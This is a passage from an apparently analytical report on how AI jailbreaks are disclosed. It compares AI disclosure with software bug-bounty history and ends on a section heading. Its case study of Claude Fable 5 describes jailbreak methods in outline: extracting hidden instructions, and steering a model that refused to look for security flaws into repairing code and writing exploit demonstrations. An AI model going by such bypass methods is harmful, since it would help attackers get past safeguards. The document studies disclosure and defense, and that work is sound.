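It is unclear whether companies fix public jailbreaks faster. VentureBeat described Pliny's GPT-4o prompt as already patched, which suggests that OpenAI responded fairly quickly to that exact wording. But the jailbreak that still worked on Claude in November 2026 has the same name as one in Cullen's 2025 advisory, which lists Claude among the affected services. If it is the same jailbreak, more than a year of publicity did not lead to a lasting fix.

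Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, describes dozens of software flaws that the firm Alt Security found in tools connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. All five flaws that the firm had identified publicly had fixes, while many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have prompted the fixes, but security researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, which would produce the same pattern.

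The public record also makes private reporting look worse than it is. Outsiders hear mainly about the failures, because people whose reports lead to a quick repair have nothing to complain about, and those who signed an NDA can't talk about it. Companies could correct this by publishing how many jailbreaks people report to them and how long each repair takes.

The clearest argument against publishing a jailbreak immediately is that abusers can copy it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking techniques to troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. If a hobbyist posts a prompt that works, a group like that can use it without having to find its own. The risk is greatest before the provider fixes the flaw, which is when an impatient discoverer is most likely to post.

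Publishing results without the prompt can still help abusers a little, because they can use each model's success rate to choose which models to try first. Barton-Cooper had no neutral body to ask, so he had to decide for himself how much detail was safe.

Publication puts pressure on the provider because customers, politicians and competitors can see the flaw. A private report does so only if the reporter can credibly threaten to publish later. An embargo preserves that threat, but an indefinite NDA removes it, so the company can take as long as it likes. AIM-Nelson's 94 days would have been a fairly ordinary embargo if both sides had agreed to it at the start.

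Private reporting is weakest at warning other companies. The two jailbreaks in Cullen's advisory worked on several services with almost the same wording, and at least one affected ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek. In Barton-Cooper's later tests, his jailbreak got fully harmful answers to at least 84% of requests on the nine most vulnerable models, but never succeeded on Anthropic's newest ones. If he had told only Anthropic, the companies that most needed the warning wouldn't have received it.

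A post on X reaches every company at once, but it also reaches abusers. Under the bounty NDAs, someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI or Anthropic has no clear right to tell the other company about it. The companies can share what they learn through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members use that arrangement.

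A neutral coordinator can pass a report to every affected company without posting it publicly. CERT/CC already does this for some jailbreaks. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws directly to CERT/CC's process. With it, a discoverer wouldn't have to write to seven companies and guess which addresses they check. But CERT/CC can't make a company answer, and Anthropic reportedly stopped replying to a researcher who had been working with CERT's staff.

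## What did software and device makers learn from punishing or paying people who broke their products?

Software companies were arguing with uninvited testers long before chatbots existed. Some sued or banned people who found flaws, some paid them, and a few did both. Their experience is better documented than that of AI companies, but some of its lessons depend on ordinary software being easier to fix than an AI model.

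### The NTIA survey

In 2015 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) brought companies, researchers and civil-society groups together to discuss how people should report software flaws. One of the working groups surveyed 414 security researchers, about half of them in the United States, and published the results in 2016 as *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. Of the researchers surveyed, 92% typically reported flaws to the company or through a third party, 4% usually went public, and 4% usually told nobody.

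People who reported flaws cared more about hearing back from the company than about money. Only 15% expected to be paid, but 70% expected the company to keep in touch while it investigated. Almost everyone expected to be told when the flaw was fixed, but only 58% had been. More than a quarter had made a flaw public because a company missed a deadline, and another 20% had considered it. Of those who wanted a deadline, only 18% thought a company should meet it whatever the circumstances.

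In the survey, 60% of researchers worried about legal action, but this evidently didn't usually stop most of them from reporting flaws. Since 92% of the sample usually reported, about half or more must have been worried and reported anyway. The 60% is the survey's most quoted figure, and both NTIA and Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, describe the worry as a reason researchers might not work with a company. The figure comes from a question about what made people hesitate to disclose or report a flaw, which didn't cover what they did next.

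The respondents were also volunteers, whom the working group found through the press, social media and personal contacts. The group expected them to know more about disclosure than most people who find flaws. People who sell flaws for a living had little reason to fill in a government-backed survey, so 92% is probably too high for researchers in general. It is probably even less accurate for people who jailbreak chatbots for fun, many of whom may never have heard of coordinated disclosure.

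A newer survey suggests that the worry has some basis. In *Under Pressure* (2026), 69% of the security researchers and journalists surveyed said they or their employer had been threatened with legal action. That figure reflects reported threats rather than fears, but it includes reporters who cover criminal gangs, and people who have been threatened may be more likely to answer a survey about threats.

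### Sony and the PlayStation key

People were jailbreaking phones and games consoles long before they jailbroke AI models. Jailbreaking a device means removing the maker's limits on which software it will run. George Hotz became famous in 2007, when at 17 he unlocked an iPhone so it worked on other phone networks.

In January 2011 Hotz published a secret key for the PlayStation 3. With it, people could make the console accept their own software as if Sony had approved it. He built on work that the group fail0verflow had presented in Berlin a few days earlier. Hotz said he was against piracy, but the key also helped people run copied games.

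Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow on January 11, accusing them of breaking the anti-hacking and digital-locks laws, among other claims. A judge soon ordered Hotz to stop distributing the key, and the court let Sony demand records of visitors to his website. Sony and Hotz announced a settlement in April. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent ban on hacking Sony's products, with a penalty of $10,000 for each violation.

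The settlement restrained Hotz, but copies of the key were already all over the internet. In February, one of Sony's own marketing accounts on Twitter had reposted it by mistake.

The lawsuit also made Sony unpopular with hackers. In early April the loose hacking collective Anonymous knocked some of Sony's websites offline and said it was retaliating for the case. Later that month intruders stole personal data from about 77 million PlayStation Network accounts, and Sony shut the network down for more than three weeks. Anonymous denied stealing the data. No public evidence shows that the intruders were motivated by the lawsuit, and the number of accounts made Sony an attractive target regardless.

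Sony eventually started paying for this kind of work, opening a public bounty program in June 2020 with rewards of at least $50,000 for critical flaws in the PlayStation 4. Google had already paid Hotz $150,000 in 2014 for breaking into one of its Chromebook laptops.

### Apple's slower change of mind

Apple never sued Hotz over the iPhone, but in 2009 it asked the US Copyright Office to reject an exemption that would make jailbreaking clearly legal. It argued, among other things, that a hacked phone could be used to disrupt cell towers. The exemption was approved in July 2010.

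A year later Apple hired one of the best-known jailbreakers. Nicholas Allegra, a student who called himself Comex, had written JailbreakMe, which could jailbreak an iPhone when its owner visited a web page. He started as an intern in 2011 and left after about a year. He said he had forgotten to reply to an email about staying on.

Apple too was still punishing people in November 2011, when it expelled the researcher Charlie Miller from its developer program after he put an app in the App Store to demonstrate a flaw in the iPhone. Miller had hidden the app's real purpose from Apple's reviewers, so Apple had a decent case. But it had banned someone with a long record of finding serious flaws in its products.

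Apple didn't offer a bounty until 2016, and then only to invited researchers, with a top prize of $200,000. Zerodium, a broker that sells hacking methods to governments, had offered $1 million in 2015 for a way to break into an iPhone remotely. Apple opened its program to everyone in December 2019 and raised the top prize to $1 million, then to $2 million in 2025.

Since 2020 Apple has also lent researchers iPhones with some of the usual restrictions removed, on one-year loans that can be renewed. Borrowers must promptly report any flaws they find, and Apple decides when they can publish. Ben Hawkes, who then led Google's security team Project Zero, said his team couldn't accept those terms because it publishes after 90 days whether or not a company has fixed the flaw. OpenAI's NDA puts people off for much the same reason, though Apple normally lets borrowers publish once it has released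 a fix.

Paying researchers didn't end their complaints. In September 2021 Denis Tokarev, a Russian researcher, published three unpatched iPhone flaws. He said he had reported them months earlier, and that Apple had fixed a fourth without crediting him. Apple apologized for the delay. Apple offered a million-dollar bounty, but Tokarev still published, for the reason researchers gave in the NTIA survey.

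Apple also continued to take legal action. In August 2019, a week after announcing the research phones, it sued Corellium, a company that sold virtual iPhones to security researchers.

Public iPhone jailbreaks became rarer over these years, but Apple was also making the phone much harder to break into, and anyone who found a way in could sell it to a broker for a large sum. Two companies are too few to separate these causes or to show that Apple's approach worked and Sony's didn't. Both companies did end up paying outsiders to do things they had once treated as an attack.

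### Does more money bring better reports?

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounties for two web browsers over about three years. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards for flaws in Chrome, an average of about $1,160 each. Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 rewards for flaws in Firefox, an average of about $3,000 each. Bounty hunters found 28% of the flaws fixed and announced in Chrome over the period, and 24% of those in Firefox.

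Mozilla's and Google's reward programs each cost about $190,000 a year, which looked cheap compared with hiring full-time security researchers. Mozilla offered a fixed amount, while Google mostly paid little but occasionally gave a large prize. It is hard to say whether the chance of a large prize attracted more people, because the companies' browsers also differed in design and in how many serious flaws they had.

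Most people who won a reward in either program won only one. Few of them could have been making a living from it.

A study of a sudden rise in rewards gives better evidence about the effect of money. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its top reward for flaws in its main products, from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, 2025) compared the 18 months before the rise with the six months after it, and also looked at two other Google bounty programs whose rewards hadn't changed. Most of the team worked for Google and had access to its internal data.

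Google received reports of about 37% more distinct flaws a month after the rise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the total would have grown anyway. The increase in the best reports was much clearer. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7, while the average payment for one rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. Google also received reports of three more flaws a month in its most sensitive systems. The other two programs had no significant increase of either kind.

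Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in pay. For exceptional reports it was 1.34, so supply grew faster than pay, but that estimate rests on a handful of reports a month, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 5.39. For high- or critical-severity flaws, Google paid more than three times as much for each and got 55% more of them, an elasticity of only 0.24.

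The number of newcomers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues think this is because most participants come across flaws by accident or look for them as a hobby. They need to be paid enough to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more than that makes little difference. The extra money mainly drew professionals, some of whom had been looking at easier targets in the same program.

Older data from many companies suggest that pay has a weaker effect. Sridhar and Ng studied more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne programs and found that the number of reports typically changed little with pay, according to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). The two findings are compatible if money improves the quality of reports more than it increases their number.

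OpenAI may therefore have attracted a few very good testers, without persuading many hobbyists to apply, when it doubled its biology bounty to $50,000 in July 2026. Even the good testers may not have come, because OpenAI promises the full prize only for a complete universal jailbreak. Google pays for thousands of possible flaws of different sizes, so a professional can plan an income around its program much more easily.

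### The cost of keeping bad reports out

AI has recently created a problem for bounties by making it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports.

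Platforms have responded by making it harder to take part. Some limit how many reports a newcomer can send, and Cantina asks for a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam. Others require a working demonstration of the flaw, which can backfire badly. Oyama and colleagues mention that reviewers closed reports of leaked private keys without payment because the finders hadn't shown that they could exploit the keys. To show that, the finders would have had to carry out an actual attack.

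Their paper models what such rules do to a company. Researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. The company bears the damage if an attacker finds a flaw first, pays a bounty if a researcher does, and pays staff to read the reports. A researcher takes part only if the expected reward is worth the effort of searching and the trouble of dealing with the platform. Stricter rules add to that trouble for honest researchers but not for attackers, who never use the platform.

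In the paper's worked example, tightening the rules cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by 9% because attackers find flaws first more often. At a moderate reading cost, the total barely changes, and at higher reading costs the company saves money. The more a company would lose from an attack, the more bad reports it must receive before strict rules are worthwhile.

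These numbers come from a model with chosen inputs, in which the company leaves its bounty unchanged. But the reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. Application forms, vetting and NDAs burden honest testers, while someone who wants to misuse a jailbreak can avoid them all. An AI company may also be tempted to set these barriers too high. If a terrorist used a jailbreak to build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on the public, whereas the whole burden of reading bad reports falls on the company.

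### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

On April 2, 2026, someone calling themselves Nightmare Eclipse published a flaw in Microsoft Defender, the security program built into Windows, with working code to exploit it. By late May they had published six flaws in Windows and its security tools. Attackers had used the first three in real break-ins, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more*.

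GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-sharing site where the exploits appeared, banned the researcher on May 23. A few days later, Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) said nobody had told the company about the flaws before they became public. It called publishing exploit code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable" and added that Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity."

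The researcher accused Microsoft of deleting the account they used to report flaws, withholding bounties and removing their name from at least one advisory. They also said they had tried to contact the company before publishing and been ignored, according to CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Doubles Down on Opposition to Public Disclosure*. A Microsoft spokesperson told the magazine that the company doesn't remove accounts from its reporting portal and couldn't tell which account the researcher meant. The correspondence between the researcher and Microsoft isn't public, so outsiders can't determine who is right.

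Many security professionals took Microsoft's mention of its Digital Crimes Unit as a threat. Katie Moussouris, who had built the company's first bounty program, argued that publishing a flaw without warning is less bad than telling nobody, and that threats from companies lead researchers to keep quiet. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security engineer, pointed out that the company had once hired a researcher known as SandboxEscaper after she published exploits without warning, Notebookcheck reported.

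Microsoft backed down on June 1, saying it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research," according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*. Microsoft said it would still work with the police when someone broke the law and harmed customers. Nightmare Eclipse replied by suggesting that Microsoft had already taken legal action against them.

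In September the researcher identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of the Microsoft team that handles reports of security flaws. By his account, summarized in *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026), Microsoft told him in September 2024 that he was losing his job because it suspected him of sharing information about a flaw with outsiders, but never told him which flaw or which outsiders. He says he turned down a settlement of €55,000 plus a year's salary, sued in a German labor court and lost, at a cost of more than $200,000. Microsoft hadn't publicly responded when Burnel wrote.

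Naceri said the dispute "was never about the bounties," which makes the case weaker evidence about disclosure than it seemed in the summer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited it in August as a warning about what happens when companies make legal threats or break their promises. But Microsoft's apparent threat came after he had published all six flaws, so it can't have caused him to publish them. He had also been credited with finding flaws through an established reporting program since 2020, so he presumably knew how to report one, and an easier process wouldn't have restored the job he had lost.

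Punishing him didn't stop him either. By September 8 he had published four more Windows exploits. Just before that, he released exploits for products from three other companies (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). He published another Windows exploit in November (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*). Perhaps nothing Microsoft did by then would have made much difference. A highly skilled person with a grudge isn't typical of people who find flaws, and a company shouldn't design its whole policy around one. But Microsoft's response to Naceri also alarmed many researchers who had no quarrel with the company.

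### Where a jailbreak differs from a software bug

The lessons about how people react probably apply to AI better than the lessons about repairs and prices. A jailbreaker who hears nothing for three months is likely to be about as annoyed as a researcher who reported a flaw in Windows and got no reply, and about as likely to notice when a company threatens someone else. Some people look for both jailbreaks and software flaws.

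A software flaw usually has a definite fix, but a blocked jailbreak may work again with a few changed words. Software patches can fail too, and one of Naceri's exploits got around Microsoft's patch for an earlier one. Still, a company that pays for a jailbreak can be less confident of fixing the problem than one that pays for a software flaw, because the jailbreak may be only one example of a wider weakness.

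Bounties are harder to run for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Google can count duplicate reports of the same flaw and pay for it once. With jailbreaks, somebody has to decide whether a reworded prompt is a new finding, and a company that pays for every variant could keep paying for a long time. Finifter and colleagues' calculation would also be hard to repeat for jailbreaks, because it requires a list of separate, repaired flaws.

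AI companies have a big advantage because they run most of their models on their own servers, where a new classifier can protect every user as soon as they switch it on. Microsoft has to wait for customers to install its patches, and Sony couldn't change a console whose owner refused to update it. An AI company might therefore need a shorter embargo than a software company for the same amount of work. The advantage disappears with open-weight models, which are in much the same position as the PlayStation 3 after Hotz published the key.

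Because AI companies run the servers, they can also cut off a user without going to court. Sony needed a court to restrain Hotz, who owned his PlayStation and could take it apart offline. OpenAI can close an account in seconds, and nobody outside the company reviews the decision. Banning a hobbyist attracts far less attention than suing one, so AI companies may repeat the older industry's mistakes without noticing.

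A flaw in one company's software often affects only that company's products, unless other programs share the flawed component. But some jailbreaks work on competing models that share no code. Apple alone sets the publication date for flaws found with its research phones. That rule would be a poor fit for a jailbreak that also works on six other companies' models.

The harm can also come sooner. An attacker with an exploit for Windows still has to find a vulnerable computer and break into it, and its owner may install a patch first. Someone with a working jailbreak can get dangerous instructions in the next reply, and the company can't take them back by fixing the flaw later. That person still has to carry out the instructions, which may be very difficult, but the company has lost its best chance to stop them.

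A jailbreak can produce harmful text at once, which also complicates the demand for proof. To show that a jailbreak works, a researcher may have to obtain the text that the safeguard was meant to block, then store it and send it to someone. Bounty platforms that insist on a full demonstration are asking for something riskier than a demonstration that makes a program crash. A provider could instead accept the prompt with a redacted answer, then run the prompt to confirm that it works.

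## What happened when a jailbreak report on Claude Fable 5 reached the US government?

In June 2026, two days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, US officials heard that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. An AI company can often repair a safeguard on its own servers within days, but the government didn't wait for Anthropic to do so, and by the next evening nobody could use the model.

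### Launch week and Pliny's claim

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human expert. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let only selected organizations use Mythos, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Anthropic released Fable to the public on June 9 with classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials hadn't objected. No one had found a universal jailbreak in the company's pre-launch bounty.

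Shortly after the launch, Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable. They posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what they said were the model's hidden instructions.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. In its view, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, a weakness that nearly all language models share. The classifiers that guard against the worst risks run separately, and Anthropic said it had found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past them. It also said some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

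This dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. A model's refusal is one layer of protection, and Pliny may well have got past it. Anthropic counts something as a true jailbreak only if it also defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Outsiders can't determine which model wrote the answers.

Pliny's posts and the Amazon report came in the same week and are easy to confuse. But Axios doesn't mention Pliny in its account of what alarmed the White House, and neither does *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved.

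### From Amazon to the White House

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon's researchers found the bypass while stress-testing Fable, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about every leading company's models.

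This version comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted the disclosure to sound unplanned. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, but Axios doesn't name them or say whether they had findings of their own. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then called a meeting of top White House officials, The Decoder reported.

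The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, with no details of the threat.

Soon after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get the government's approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. President Trump had signed off on the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the rule would have covered its own foreign employees, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both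 models for everyone.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

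Amazon's report set off the order, but officials already had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The administration had labeled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its models. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that officials also suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though the evidence was unclear and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied that the earlier disputes influenced the order, according to Tom's Hardware. Still, if the same report had been about a company on better terms with the White House, officials might have called the company and let it fix the problem privately.

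### How dangerous was the finding?

The fullest outside description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, formerly of Microsoft, who runs Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to look for security problems but helped repair the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

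Moussouris didn't consider this a bypass. Programmers need AI models that can fix a bug, explain why the fix matters and check that it works. She thinks no company can remove that ability without making the model worse at defense. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

She is well qualified to judge and serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison quotes. But Anthropic chose her to read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it.

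Anthropic also tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what other people could do with the method, because flaws that people already know about, or have planted themselves, may be fairly easy to find. A more informative test would use the method to look for flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic hasn't described such a test.

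This gap matters because the government was worried about Mythos-level abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Someone with that view would not be very reassured by Haiku's success, because they would worry about what else the same jailbreak might unlock.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic replied that making it an industry standard to recall a model over one narrow potential jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

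Anthropic had the stronger case if, as Herrera and Nolan say the press reported, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. No one knows how to build those. That same month, Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

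According to Anthropic, the department's AI testing center later examined Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." If that summary is accurate, the government's own experts praised the original safeguards of a product it had taken off the market, although strong safeguards can still have flaws.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about a fix, since Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported method. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests, which is roughly the problem she had warned about.

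### A scale from 0 to 4

Officials and Anthropic had spent a day arguing about whether a jailbreak was serious without any agreed way to measure it. When Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
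|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does the same method help with? | A single flaw | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work and skill with AI does an attack take? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
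| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the method? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can't lower the result, but they can raise it if the sum understates the danger, for example because the company can't fix the problem soon.

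In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken present-day model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and every security scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is 0. A 0 on that axis makes the jailbreak CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or public it is. The same jailbreak would have received a higher rating if it had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could.

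At the other extreme, Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

The Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0 too, if one accepts Anthropic's tests, because weaker models could do the same things. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which doesn't make the scale wrong, but the rating depends heavily on who measures the capability gain and which tasks they use. An official who suspected that the method could do more than Amazon had tried would have chosen harder tasks.

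The fourth axis, discoverability, gives the reporter some control over the rating. A reporter who publishes a confidential method raises its discoverability score from 0 to the maximum, and because the scores are added together, that could be enough to move the jailbreak up a level.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how it responds to new jailbreaks, so someone who reports a jailbreak confidentially may wait longer for a fix than someone who publishes it. Anthropic could avoid rewarding publication by giving confidential reports a fixed deadline, whatever their score.

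The draft is also unclear about how to score an easy jailbreak that someone reports in confidence. One rule gives it the full score because anyone might find it by accident, and another gives it 0 because the reporter is keeping it secret. The full score seems safer, because the reporter's silence offers little protection if other people are likely to try the same ordinary request soon.

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security, compares the draft with CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that companies have used to rate software flaws for almost two decades. The US government recently stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS scores, partly because they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. A jailbreak score could mislead people in a similar way, because the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an AI agent that can change a company's systems than in a customer service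 chatbot.

The newsletter also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer to see it owned by a group such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The newsletter's author isn't neutral, having helped found OWASP's project for scoring AI flaws, but Anthropic and several other companies with a stake in the ratings also belong to that project.

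*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the industry's Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale would at least stop a jailbreak from being rated critical at one company and trivial at another. It wouldn't address the newsletter's main objection, because the Forum's members would still be rating their own products.

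### Reporting a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic

Anthropic opened its HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks when Fable returned. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the program is unpaid but open to anyone, requires no NDA, and lets participants report jailbreaks to other affected companies and publish on an agreed date.

The published list of what Fable's classifiers should block gives participants some idea of what Anthropic will take seriously. It includes ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Getting Fable to find a flaw that other models can find would be only a minor jailbreak. Revealing Fable's hidden instructions, which was part of Pliny's June announcement, doesn't count at all because Anthropic publishes them itself.

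Anthropic also blocks some of the work that participants would naturally do. It treats professional security testing and hacking for bug bounties as high-risk, and expects to keep blocking them in Fable until it can better limit access to people it trusts. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement of the program whether someone who repeatedly triggers the classifiers while preparing a report could lose their account.

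Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports, and that it would start deploying a first defense as soon as it confirmed the most severe kind of jailbreak. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for testing. Officials will therefore probably hear about any significant jailbreak that someone reports to Anthropic.

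Five months later, Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many jailbreaks were reported through the program, how it rated them or how long it took to fix them. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether good publication terms attract skilled testers when the program doesn't pay them.

### Disclosure when a report can close a product

Nobody seems to have lost an account or faced legal action for finding a way past Fable's safeguards in June. Anthropic named Amazon as a partner in drafting the severity scale, and thanked researchers when Fable came back. Amazon's case is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats people who find jailbreaks in general, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so Anthropic could hardly have banned it. Pliny's case is better evidence, and there is no report that Anthropic banned Pliny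 after the June posts. In July Pliny claimed to have another jailbreak.

The export order interrupted far more research than banning a discoverer would have, because for more than two weeks outside testers such as 0DIN couldn't look for more flaws. Moussouris had seen export rules hurt researchers before. In 2013 an international agreement on "intrusion software" accidentally covered the reporting of software flaws, and she was in the group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

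Fable stayed on sale after Pliny published a jailbreak online, but it came off the market the day after Amazon privately reported one to Anthropic and a few officials. People usually assume that publishing a jailbreak puts more pressure on a company than reporting it privately, but here the private report had more effect. This probably had more to do with who reported the jailbreak than with what they had found. AIM-Nelson had also written to American regulators that spring, and no model came off the market.

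How dangerous a jailbreak is doesn't seem to predict the reaction very well either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. That sounds worse than anything in Amazon's report, yet it doesn't seem to have led to a recall.

Amazon told Anthropic what its researchers had found, which is the usual first step in coordinated disclosure. But Fable had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic can't have had the report for long. Good practice allows telling a government about a dangerous flaw, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every NDA to allow it too. In June, though, officials had no agreed measure of severity and very little time. Someone who reports a flaw to them under those conditions can't predict whether they will ask for a repair or shut the product down.

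That uncertainty could discourage some people from reporting. A security researcher who relies on Fable to fix bugs might not want to risk losing it over a minor bypass. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched," and others regretted never getting to use the model. Someone with a grudge against a company, or with a competing product, might instead go to the US government first. Nobody has shown that either has happened since.

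Dismissing a report has become riskier for providers, even when they are right to dismiss it. Anthropic may have been right that the finding was minor, but it still lost its most powerful public model for more than two weeks while preparing to sell shares. It could probably have reduced that risk by temporarily blocking the reported method while it argued about the severity. The block would have disrupted harmless requests for a few days, but the permanent fix disrupted them too.

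Fear of another recall could also make a company more secretive, since a tester bound by a broad NDA can't easily report a jailbreak to the Treasury. Anthropic chose openness for cyber jailbreaks after officials knew about one. A company has less reason to do the same if the government doesn't yet know about its flaws.

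## How can a provider tell a researcher or hobbyist from an abuser?

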